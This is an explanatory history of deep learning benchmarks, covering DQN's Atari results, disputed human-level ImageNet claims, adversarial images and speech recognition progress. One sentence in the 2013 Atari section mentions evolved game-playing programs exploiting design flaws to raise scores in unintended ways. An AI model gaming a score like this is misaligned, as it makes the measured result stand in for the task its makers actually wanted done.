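Attempts to repeat the success of TD-Gammon, the 1992 backgammon network, in chess, Go and draughts went less well. Many researchers came to think backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice expose a program to a wide variety of positions. Other researchers showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning its estimates get steadily worse instead of settling down. Most of the field switched to simpler methods that were easier to analyse.

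Mnih and colleagues gave two reasons why learning directly from play is difficult. Consecutive screens are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order gets thousands of similar examples in a row. The program's behaviour also determines its training data. If it starts moving left more often, most of its new examples come from the left side of the screen, and it may never learn that moving left was a mistake.

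Their remedy was experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s. The program stored its last million moves, each with the screen before, the action, the reward and the screen after. It trained on moves drawn at random from this store, which mixed old situations with new ones. The 2015 version drew 32 stored moves after every four new ones, so it used each move about eight times on average. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compared replay to the way the brain's hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest. They reported that DQN played much worse without replay.

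The 2015 paper added a separate target network. When training raises the value of a move on one screen, it tends to raise the values on the next, almost identical screen as well. That raises the target, so the estimate can keep rising without reaching it. DeepMind therefore calculated the targets with an older copy of the network and updated the copy only once every 10,000 steps.

A program that always chose the move with the highest Q-value might never discover that another move was better. DQN therefore began by choosing every move at random. Over its first million frames, the share of random moves fell to one in ten, where it stayed for the rest of training. During testing, one move in twenty was random.

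During training, DeepMind also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, because some games award single points and others thousands. This let DeepMind use the same settings for every game, but DQN learned to score often, without preferring moves that earned more points. The tests still measured the actual score.

### Seven games in 2013

The first experiment used the same network design for all seven games. The table shows average scores except for the human score, which is an expert's median after about two hours of play on each game. The middle column gives the better of two earlier learning programs, both of which used hand-designed features.

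| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both of these programs on all seven games, but Mnih and colleagues claimed only six in the paper's summary because another method scored higher on Space Invaders. That method evolves networks by selecting the best players instead of training them by gradient descent. Its best game scored 1,720, while DQN's best scored 1,075. The researchers objected that the method depended on finding one fixed sequence of moves that happened to work. They also noted that evolved players had exploited design flaws in several Atari games, a small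 but real example of programs raising a score in ways that a game's makers hadn't intended.

DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. On Beam Rider it scored only 55 per cent as much as the expert, though the team described this as close to human performance. On Seaquest it scored 6 per cent as much. The team said DQN fell short on Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders because these games require strategies that extend over long periods.

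### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the Nature paper, DeepMind trained a larger network for much longer. The team chose the training settings by trying them on five games and then used them unchanged on all 49, so the other 44 were a test of whether the method carried over to new games. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 games.

Scores in different games aren't directly comparable, so the paper placed each one on a scale from random play (0 per cent) to a professional games tester (100 per cent):

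normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) ÷ (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2:

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 ÷ 30.1 ≈ 1,327 per cent

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring an underground temple, the tester scored 4,367 while DQN and random play both scored 0:

100 × (0 − 0) ÷ (4,367 − 0) = 0 per cent

Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, reprinted the scores for all 49 games. These are some of the best, middling and worst:

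| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,925 | 5,947 | 101% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 79% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
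| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The largest percentages are partly due to the formula. In Video Pinball, the tester did only slightly better than random play, so the formula divides by a small number. DQN scored about two and a half times as much as the tester, which is impressive but much less so than 2,539 per cent suggests. The median over all 49 games, 93.5 per cent, is a better summary than the mean of 241 per cent.

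### Did DQN beat people on 29 games?

DQN beat the professional game tester on 23 of the 49 games, according to the scores that Daley and Amato reprinted. DeepMind counted a game as human-level if DQN reached at least 75 per cent on a normalised scale, where 100 per cent is the tester's score, and 29 games met that standard. In six of those games (Enduro, Fishing Derby, H.E.R.O., Ice Hockey, Q*bert and Up and Down), DQN came close to the tester's score but didn't beat it. ZME Science mistakenly reported that DQN "outperformed professional game testers in 29 of the 49 games".

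Even the count of 23 wins is a little generous. In Time Pilot, DQN was ahead by 22 points out of nearly 6,000, while its score typically varied by 1,600 from one game to the next. The human scores also came from a single tester. The expert in the 2013 paper scored 3,690 at Space Invaders, more than twice the 2015 tester's score and well above DQN's 1,976. The conditions of the two tests may have differed, but DQN's win at Space Invaders clearly depended on who was playing and how.

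Daley and Amato reproduced DQN's overall result more closely than its scores on individual games. They trained their own, faster version of DQN on the same 49 games, and it reached the 75 per cent standard on 33 and exceeded 100 per cent on 24. But it scored 60 per cent on Frostbite, where DeepMind's version had scored 6, and only 65 per cent on Space Invaders. Each set of scores comes from one training run per game, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

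### Hours or weeks?

Many readers also learned that DQN had mastered the games quickly. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview with Stuart Russell, described a network that played "better than humans in a matter of hours", and Russell said that a newborn baby who did that would seem possessed. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) reprinted the interview, and a later article in The Conversation repeated the phrase. Physics Today's *Computer learns to play classic video games* (2015), a summary of a BBC report, put the time at "a few hours".

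The amount of play was much greater. DeepMind trained DQN for 50 million moves on each game, and each move lasted four frames, which makes 200 million frames. An Atari console shows 60 frames a second:

200,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 926 hours, or about 38 days

The tester practiced each game for about two hours. DQN practiced each one more than 460 times as long, for a total of more than five years across all 49 games.

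"Hours" could refer to how long the computer ran, since a simulated game can run much faster than a real one. Even with a carefully optimised program and a 2016 graphics card, Daley and Amato needed 25 hours per game for standard DQN, and DeepMind's computers were older. The 2013 paper reports about 50,000 training steps every half hour. At that speed, the 12.5 million steps per game in the 2015 experiment would take about five days. A few hours may have been enough for good play on an easy game such as Breakout, but the phrase is wrong by either measure for the full 2015 experiment.

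### How much did DQN know at the start?

Walsh (2015) wrote in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* that the program "was not given any background knowledge about the games". This is nearly true, since DQN started with no information about what a ball, a paddle or an enemy was, or what any joystick move did. The two earlier programs in the 2013 comparison had more help, including a step that separated moving objects from the background.

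DeepMind's engineers built some general assumptions into DQN. They used a convolutional network, assuming that the same patterns are worth detecting anywhere on the screen. They stacked four frames because they assumed that motion matters, and they cropped the picture to roughly the area the program needed to see. In 2013 they also made one adjustment for a particular game, Space Invaders. DQN normally received every fourth frame, but the game's lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible in those frames. The team noticed this and gave it every third frame instead.

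DQN's method of learning was general, and DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games. But it trained a new network from scratch for each game, so no single network could play them all. The network trained on Breakout had learned nothing about Pong, although both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that starting with so little knowledge was a weakness. Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After 38 days of play, DQN reached only 6 per cent of the tester's level. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. Within 20 minutes, both had beaten the tester's average of 4,335 points, with single games of 7,810 and 6,710. The trial was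 informal and the two players wanted to show that people learn faster, but the gap between them and DQN is too large for that to explain.

Lake and colleagues thought that people learn an Atari game quickly because they work out what the objects are and what the player is trying to do. A person can then switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. DQN would need retraining for each new goal. Lake and colleagues also expected that changing the colours of the objects would ruin DQN's performance, but they did not report testing this.

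A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because an adult brings years of experience to a new game and DQN brings none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, since people never start from nothing and machines that learn like people shouldn't either. The objection weakens any claim that DQN's learning method is 460 times worse than a person's. But DQN is still slow to learn something new, and a forecast of how soon such programs could act outside games depends on that speed. Hassabis acknowledged to PBS at the time that DQN could not transfer what it had learned from one situation to another, which even toddlers can do.

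### Where DQN failed

DQN did best at games that reward fast, accurate reactions, such as Boxing and Video Pinball. It scored below 10 per cent on five games: Asteroids, Frostbite, Gravitar, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Volodymyr Mnih, the lead author, told PBS that it did poorly at games that need planning and foresight, such as Ms. Pac-Man.

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest example of the problem. The player has to get past several hazards to reach a key before scoring any points. DQN explored by pressing buttons at random, which almost never gets that far. Until the network receives its first reward, it can't learn from the score which moves are better, so more practice of the same kind hardly helps. Frostbite is easier in this respect because the player earns points for each ice floe. Without those points, as Lake and colleagues noted, DQN would have had to build a whole igloo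 by chance before it could learn that doing so was worthwhile.

The Q-values themselves were also too high. DeepMind researchers explained why in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). Suppose four moves are all worth exactly 10 points, but the network's estimates are 9.5, 9.8, 10.2 and 10.9. The target uses the highest, 10.9, because taking the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high by chance. If the errors are random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess with m equally good moves is:

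(m − 1) ÷ (m + 1)

The overestimate is then 0.6 points for 4 moves and about 0.9 for 18. The researchers found overestimates in all 49 games. They corrected this by letting the current network choose the best next move and using the older copy to value it, so that a single error no longer both got a move chosen and inflated its value. The median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent.

They also tested whether DQN had partly memorised its games. Atari games involve little chance, so a fixed sequence of moves can work repeatedly from the same starting point. The standard test varied the start only slightly, by making the program wait briefly before playing. In a harder test, the program took over at 100 different points from a human expert's games, and DQN's median score fell to 47.5 per cent. Those games could also last 30 minutes instead of five, so memorising may not explain the whole drop,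 but the "human-level" result still depended a good deal on where the program started.

Later programs overcame all of these failures. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the human benchmark on every game in an enlarged set of 57, though the version with the best-known scores played 90 billion frames of each game, or about 47 years of play. The program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reached human level with about a two-hundredth of the experience.

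### The Breakout video

DeepMind's most famous demonstration of DQN is a short video of Breakout, versions of which it showed to investors and the public. At first the program misses the ball. After more training it rarely misses, and then it knocks a narrow tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks and destroys them from above. Walsh dated the tunnel to about 600 games into training, and PBS reported that the research team hadn't thought of the strategy.

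Breakout players already knew the strategy of sending the ball behind the wall. *Remaking Intelligence?* (Sormani, 2022) examines the demonstration as it appears in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, where Hassabis shows the clip to an audience at Oxford and says that the program "found the optimal strategy". Sormani compared it with David Sudnow's 1983 book about learning to play Breakout, which describes breaking through to the space behind the wall as the player's immediate aim. The clip therefore presents an ordinary early aim as a final discovery. It also ends before the wall is gone, though Sudnow had found the last few bricks the hardest part because the ball could get stuck in a loop that never touched them.

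Sormani criticizes the presentation but does not dispute the evidence in the Nature paper, which includes a plot of the network's predictions during a game of Breakout. While DQN was clearing the lowest bricks, it predicted a return of about 17. The prediction rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, and went above 23 afterwards. The network had learned from the score alone that a hole in the wall leads to many more points. This is an achievement for a program that began with random weights, even though other people, except perhaps its makers, already knew the strategy.

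The choice of Breakout for the video matters more than the editing. Breakout was DQN's third-best game out of 49 by normalised score, and its progress there is easy to follow. People who saw only this video could not have known that the same method, with the same amount of training, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

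## Did machines really beat people at recognising images by 2015?

In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that their program had beaten people at the ImageNet challenge, with a top-5 error of 4.94 per cent against a human figure of 5.1 per cent. Google reported 4.82 per cent the same month, and Microsoft reached 3.57 per cent in December. The foundation Open Philanthropy later quoted the December result beside the human figure.

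The human figure was one man's score on 1,500 photographs. That sample is too small to show that the February programs were better than he was. The December program was better than he was, but later tests suggest that it did not recognise images better than people in general.

### Where the 5.1 per cent came from

The man was Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student in the Stanford laboratory that ran the contest. He published his own account, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014), a few days after that year's results came out. On his website, he writes that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet", and that the job took "a lot of learning about dog breeds".

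In the test Russakovsky and colleagues describe, the screen showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and the annotator chose five categories. Karpathy practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, averaging about one a minute. He recognised some at once, but a dog, bird or monkey could take him several minutes.

Karpathy made 76 mistakes, or 5.1 per cent. GoogLeNet, Google's winning network in the 2014 contest, made 102 on the same photographs, or 6.8 per cent. The organisers calculated that if the two were equally good, a lead this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. They concluded in 2014 that a trained person still beat the best program, but they expected that people would soon need a lot of effort and expertise to do so.

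A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and got 12.0 per cent wrong. In nearly half of those mistakes, the annotator had overlooked the correct category in the list. If the organisers had used this score as the human figure, machines would have passed people in 2013, when the winning program's error rate was 11.7 per cent.

On the 204 photographs that two people had both labelled, at least one of them was right on all but five, an error of 2.4 per cent, against 4.9 for GoogLeNet. This measure favours the pair, since it gives them up to ten guesses per photograph. But the record-setting programs of 2015 also pooled the predictions of several networks, and nobody compared them with the pooled answers of a group of people.

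### People and programs made different mistakes

The organisers went through the mistakes by hand and sorted most of them by cause.

| Cause | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Unaware that the category existed | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts the colours | 0 | 13 |
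| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Most people can't tell many of the list's dog breeds apart, and the thirteen example pictures shown to annotators don't always help. If every example of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, has a black coat, an annotator may wrongly decide that a brown kelpie is another breed. GoogLeNet had trained on hundreds of photographs of each breed.

GoogLeNet made mistakes on objects that people recognise easily, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand. A person who sees a few feathers near a writing hand can work out that they belong to a quill. About 60 per cent of Karpathy's mistakes happened because he didn't know a breed or species or forgot a category, and hardly any happened because he failed to see what was in the picture. He and GoogLeNet could therefore have similar error rates despite very different abilities.

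### Microsoft and Google in February 2015

Both companies' records depended on training networks much deeper than AlexNet, in which the signal tends to fade or blow up on its way through the layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, traced part of this problem to the random weights with which training starts. The size of a unit's total depends on its number of inputs, n, and on the size of the weights. The ReLU then turns about half of these totals into zero, which halves the average squared signal. He and colleagues showed that the signal keeps its size from layer to layer if the starting weights have:

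standard deviation = √(2 ÷ n)

For a filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in the outputs of 256 earlier filters, n is 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. An older rule, √(1 ÷ n), did not account for the ReLU. It makes the signal too small by a factor of √2 at every layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. When the team tried both rules on a 30-layer network, it trained with the new rule but stalled completely with the older one.

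That network still did worse than one with 14 layers, so this method of setting the initial weights, called rectifier initialisation, made it possible to train very deep networks but didn't make the extra depth useful. The 4.94 per cent came from averaging six networks, the best of which had 22 unusually wide layers. The networks also used a version of the ReLU that learns a slope for negative numbers instead of turning them into zero.

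Google's method kept the signal under control throughout training, not just at the start. As the weights in early layers change, the numbers that reach later layers drift, and those layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, took each unit's totals for a small batch of photographs, subtracted their average and divided by their standard deviation. If a unit's totals for four photographs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so it can undo the change if the original values worked better. Batch normalisation let Google take much larger training steps, and its network matched its previous accuracy after 2.1 million steps instead of 31 million. An average of six such networks reached an error rate of 4.82 per cent. Ioffe and Szegedy, like the Microsoft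 team, wrote that they had exceeded human accuracy.

### Baidu's disqualified result

Baidu had briefly held the record in January, with an error of 5.98 per cent. Its team, under the scientist Ren Wu, had built a supercomputer for training neural networks and used it to train a larger model on more and sharper images. *Deep Image* (2015), the team's paper, called this a "brute force" approach and argued that it saved human effort. In May the team claimed an error of 4.58 per cent, ahead of both Microsoft and Google. Wu said the company was "leading the race in computer intelligence", according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*.

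The contest's server allowed each team two entries a week. On 2 June ImageNet (2015) announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 entries in less than six months, about four times the limit. More than 40 of them arrived within five days in March.

Extra entries help because a team can submit many slightly different versions of its program and report the luckiest. If 200 equally good programs differed only by luck, the best would beat the average by up to about 0.18 percentage points. Baidu led Google by 0.24 points. A team can also use the scores to decide what to try next, which turns the secret test into a kind of training data. ImageNet said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the company not to enter for 12 months. Wu apologised for a "mistake", but after Baidu dismissed him he said the team had broken no rules,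 as AIwire (2015) reported.

### ResNet

A deeper network should never do worse on its training data than a shallower one, because the extra layers could simply pass their input on unchanged. In practice they often did worse. Microsoft's 34-layer network had a higher error than its 18-layer one, even on the photographs it had trained on, so overfitting wasn't the cause. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found a simple remedy, which was to add the input of each block of two or three layers to its output:

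output = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. If the block works best by leaving x unchanged, training only has to push F(x) to zero, which is easier than learning to copy x through several layers. Otherwise the block learns a correction to x, called a residual, which is why the design is called a residual network, or ResNet. These connections add no weights, but they reduced the 34-layer network's top-1 error, the share of photographs for which its top-ranked label is wrong, from 28.5 to 25.0 per cent. The 34-layer network now beat the 18-layer one.

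Microsoft could then use as many as 152 layers, 19 times as many as AlexNet. The averaged predictions of six residual networks had a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent and won the 2015 contest, whose results ImageNet announced on 10 December.

### Were the differences larger than chance?

Karpathy's score on 1,500 photographs is an estimate of how he would have done on all 100,000 in the test set. Its standard error, the typical amount by which such an estimate is off because of the particular photographs in the sample, is:

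√(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points

His error rate on the whole set could therefore easily have been between 4.0 and 6.2 per cent. The programs labelled all 100,000 photographs, so their scores are much more precise. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Date | Program | Top-5 error | Gap from 5.1% | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
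| January 2015 | Baidu | 5.98% | 0.88 worse | 1.5 |
| February 2015 | Microsoft | 4.94% | 0.16 better | 0.3 |
| February 2015 | Google | 4.82% | 0.28 better | 0.5 |
| May 2015 | Baidu (disqualified) | 4.58% | 0.52 better | 0.9 |
| December 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 1.53 better | 2.7 |

The February results were too close to Karpathy's to show whether the programs were more accurate than he was. To confirm a gap of 0.16 points, he would have had to label about 73,000 photographs, which would take 1,200 hours at one a minute. ResNet's larger lead is unlikely to be due to chance, so by December 2015 a program had beaten Karpathy at this task.

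ResNet would not necessarily have beaten a better-prepared person. The two annotators' error rates differed by 6.9 percentage points, far more than ResNet's lead over Karpathy. If Karpathy had known the list of categories well enough to avoid the 18 mistakes he made because he was unaware of a category, his error rate would have been 3.9 per cent, too close to ResNet's to tell which was better.

### What the score left out

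The Microsoft team did not claim that machine vision was better than human vision in general. In the February paper, He and colleagues wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases "that are trivial for humans". Their program made no mistakes in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49 per cent of the letter openers and 36 per cent of the restaurants.

There was a similar claim about face recognition in 2014. Facebook's DeepFace program nearly matched people on a narrow yes-or-no task, judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Its accuracy was 97.35 per cent, against 97.53 per cent for people.

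More serious evidence against "superhuman" vision had been available since December 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make AlexNet mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. To make one, the researchers reversed the usual training, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the photograph. They picked a wrong label and looked for a change, r, to the photograph, x, that made this sum as small as possible:

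c × size of r + the network's error on x + r, counting the wrong label as correct

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. The researchers then searched for a value of c at which the network switched to that label. They used this method to get AlexNet to label various photographs "ostrich". The average change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The method worked on every image they tried.

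Random noise does far less damage than small changes tailored to fool a network. On handwritten digits, tailored changes reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but half the answers were still right. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples fool these networks because the networks are nearly linear. In a weighted sum, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a unit had a connection to each of the 150,528 numbers that AlexNet receives, with weights averaging 0.01 in size. Moving every number by only 0.005, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, would change the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 7.5, whereas random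 changes would mostly cancel out.

Fooling images show the opposite failure, in which a network confidently recognises something that isn't there. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them with a program that imitates evolution. The program repeatedly picks an image, alters it at random and runs it through a copy of AlexNet. If the network gives the altered image a higher confidence score for some category than that category's current best image, the altered image replaces it. One version of the program altered pixels individually and produced what looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the network's confidence in the best image was at least 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 categories. Another version produced regular patterns, and after 5,000 rounds the median confidence across all the categories was 88 per cent.

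The patterns often contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. In real photographs, red stitching is enough to distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, so training did little to make the network learn what else a baseball looks like. The network also could not answer "none of these", because softmax always divides 100 per cent among the available categories. Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining networks with an added category for fooling images. With networks for handwritten digits, they could still breed new images that fooled the retrained network, even after many rounds.

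Neither discovery changes the scores on ordinary photographs, including ResNet's 3.57 per cent error. But both show that a low error on photographs from one source is weak evidence of how a network will behave on images chosen to mislead it. People were not fooled by these images, which makes it hard to believe that the networks had learned to see as people do, only better.

### Later tests with new photographs and better labels

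Scores can also fall without an adversary. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Every program they tested did worse on the new photographs. The 152-layer ResNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 78.3 to 67.0 per cent, and AlexNet's from 56.5 to 44.0. The best program's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

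The newest programs lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. If researchers had spent years tuning their programs to the old test photographs, the newest programs should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. The progress since AlexNet was therefore real, but small differences in the test photographs could change the absolute scores, which any comparison with people depends on.

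The comparison between machines and people might still hold if people also found the new photographs harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* with five members of their research team. These five trained on 3,000 photographs, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 1,000 old photographs and 1,000 new ones.

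The team also replaced the top-5 rule, which makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that can't tell them apart can name all five whenever it sees a turtle and always be right. Under the new rule, a program or person had one guess, and any label that applied to the photograph counted as correct.

| | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015 design) | 84.2% | 75.7% |
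| Best program of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Weakest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best of the five people | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Each of the five people did about as well on the new photographs as on the old ones, so the new ones were harder only for machines. The five were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the early 2015 programs that prompted the first "superhuman" claims. ResNet-50 is a single network. The six-network version that won the contest would have scored higher, but probably not by 7.7 points, the gap between ResNet-50 and the least accurate person on the old photographs.

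On the 590 categories of lifeless objects, the best person was right more than 99 per cent of the time on both sets, while the best program was right 95 per cent of the time on the first and 89 per cent on the second. The five people had unusual preparation, and three of them had seen the test photographs while checking labels, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. The best of the five had never seen those photographs, so memory can't explain the main result. This is the fairest of the comparisons, and by its measure programs matched well-trained people on the original photographs around 2020, not 2015.

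By then, flaws in the labels were beginning to limit what the test could measure. The original annotators only confirmed whether one proposed label fitted the photograph, according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), so a wedding picture could be labelled "picket fence" because of the fence behind the couple. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) checked the original labels against a new set and found that the latest programs agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. By 2022 the best programs were right on about 97 per cent of photographs if any valid label counted. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined their remaining apparent mistakes and found that nearly half were correct, but 40 per cent were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

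In the most thorough check so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues found that about 12 per cent of the original labels on the standard validation photographs are wrong, that a third of the photographs fit more than one category, and that 3.8 per cent fit none. The organisers had estimated in 2014 that only 0.3 per cent of labels were wrong, but they had looked closely only at photographs that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had missed. If the secret test labels are equally poor, ResNet's five guesses must have included a wrong official label, and been marked correct, on at least 8 per cent of the photographs, and Karpathy's on nearly 7 per cent.

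A gap of one or two points between a person and a program means little on a test with so many bad labels. Correcting the labels raises the scores of general-purpose models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 points, but raises those of programs trained specifically on ImageNet by at most 1.2, presumably because these programs had learned some of the labels' errors. Volkov and colleagues got their best labels from people and language models working together, so a new comparison of people and machines using those labels would still depend partly on machine judgments.

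## What did speech recognition and sequence-to-sequence models add?

Deep learning made large gains in speech recognition in 2011, a year before AlexNet. By 2015 the best error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations was about 8 per cent. In 2014, researchers at Google and the University of Montreal used neural networks to translate whole sentences, and within a year similar networks could caption photographs and hold simple conversations. Most of these programs were clearly worse than people, but they mattered because researchers had built them in much the same way for very different tasks.

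### The Switchboard test

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls in which two strangers discuss a set topic. Researchers score a program's transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a caller says "please call me back on Monday" and the program writes "please call back on a Sunday". It has missed "me", added "a" and got "Monday" wrong, which makes three errors in six words, or 50 per cent.

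*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the older method, whose two main parts are a hidden Markov model and a Gaussian mixture model. The hidden Markov model represents speech as a series of states, each a small part of a speech sound, and is used to find the most probable path through them. This requires a measure of how well each short slice of the recording fits each state. The Gaussian mixture model provides that measure by describing every state with a set of bell curves.

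In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) at Microsoft replaced the bell curves with a neural network and left the rest of the system, including the hidden Markov model, unchanged. The network received a slice of sound with the five slices on either side, and gave a probability for each of 9,304 states. The error rate fell from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent.

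Speech researchers had tried neural networks with a single hidden layer twenty years earlier, with modest success. In the Microsoft experiment, a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 22.4 per cent, while a seven-layer network with about the same number of weights had a rate of 17.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from depth. The seven-layer network, trained on 309 hours of speech, also did slightly better than a more elaborate version of the older method trained on 2,000 hours.

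The team later learned that 36 of the 40 people in the test calls also spoke in the training calls, which could have made the test too easy. But on a second test with no shared speakers, the error rate also fell by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

Older methods had at times done better than the starting point of 24 per cent. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of results, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the test recordings changed over the years.

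| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov model | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University, older method | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM, older method at its best | 15.2% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep network | 16.1% |
| 2015 | IBM, several deep networks | 8.0% |

In 2011, deep learning roughly matched the results IBM had achieved in 2004 with a much more complicated system. The best error rate then almost halved over the next four years. IBM's 2015 system combined two kinds of neural network, trained on nearly 2,000 hours of calls, and used other models to estimate which words were likely to follow each other. Its error rate on a harder set of calls was still 14.1 per cent.

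Saon and colleagues put the human error rate at about 4 per cent and expected machines to reach it within a decade. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that IBM had reduced its own error rate to 5.5 per cent, which was still higher than that of the people IBM tested. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports a later record of 4.3 per cent, but warns that most of the test speakers were in the training data and that the human error rate might have been overestimated. As with ImageNet, it is hard to say exactly when machines caught up with people.

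### Learning to spell from sound

Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, under Andrew Ng, tried to remove most of the remaining hand-designed parts of speech recognition systems. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) trained one network to turn sound directly into letters, without a hidden Markov model or a dictionary of speech sounds. The network learned to spell phonetically, so it wrote "are there any tickets for the game" as "arther n tickets for the game", which a separate language model then corrected.

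The Deep Speech team recorded 5,000 hours of people reading aloud, and mixed in noise from online videos to make more examples. People change how they speak in noisy places, so the team also played loud noise through the readers' headphones. On a new test of noisy speech, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1 per cent, against 30.5 per cent for the best commercial system.

Deep Speech's simpler design was less accurate on ordinary telephone calls. Its error rate on the Switchboard calls was 12.6 per cent, and IBM reached 8.0 per cent five months later. But the Baidu team could easily reuse its method across languages. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) described English and Mandarin versions that needed "essentially no expert knowledge of the languages". The team concluded that a single system better than people in most situations was "imminently achievable".

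### Translation with an encoder and a decoder

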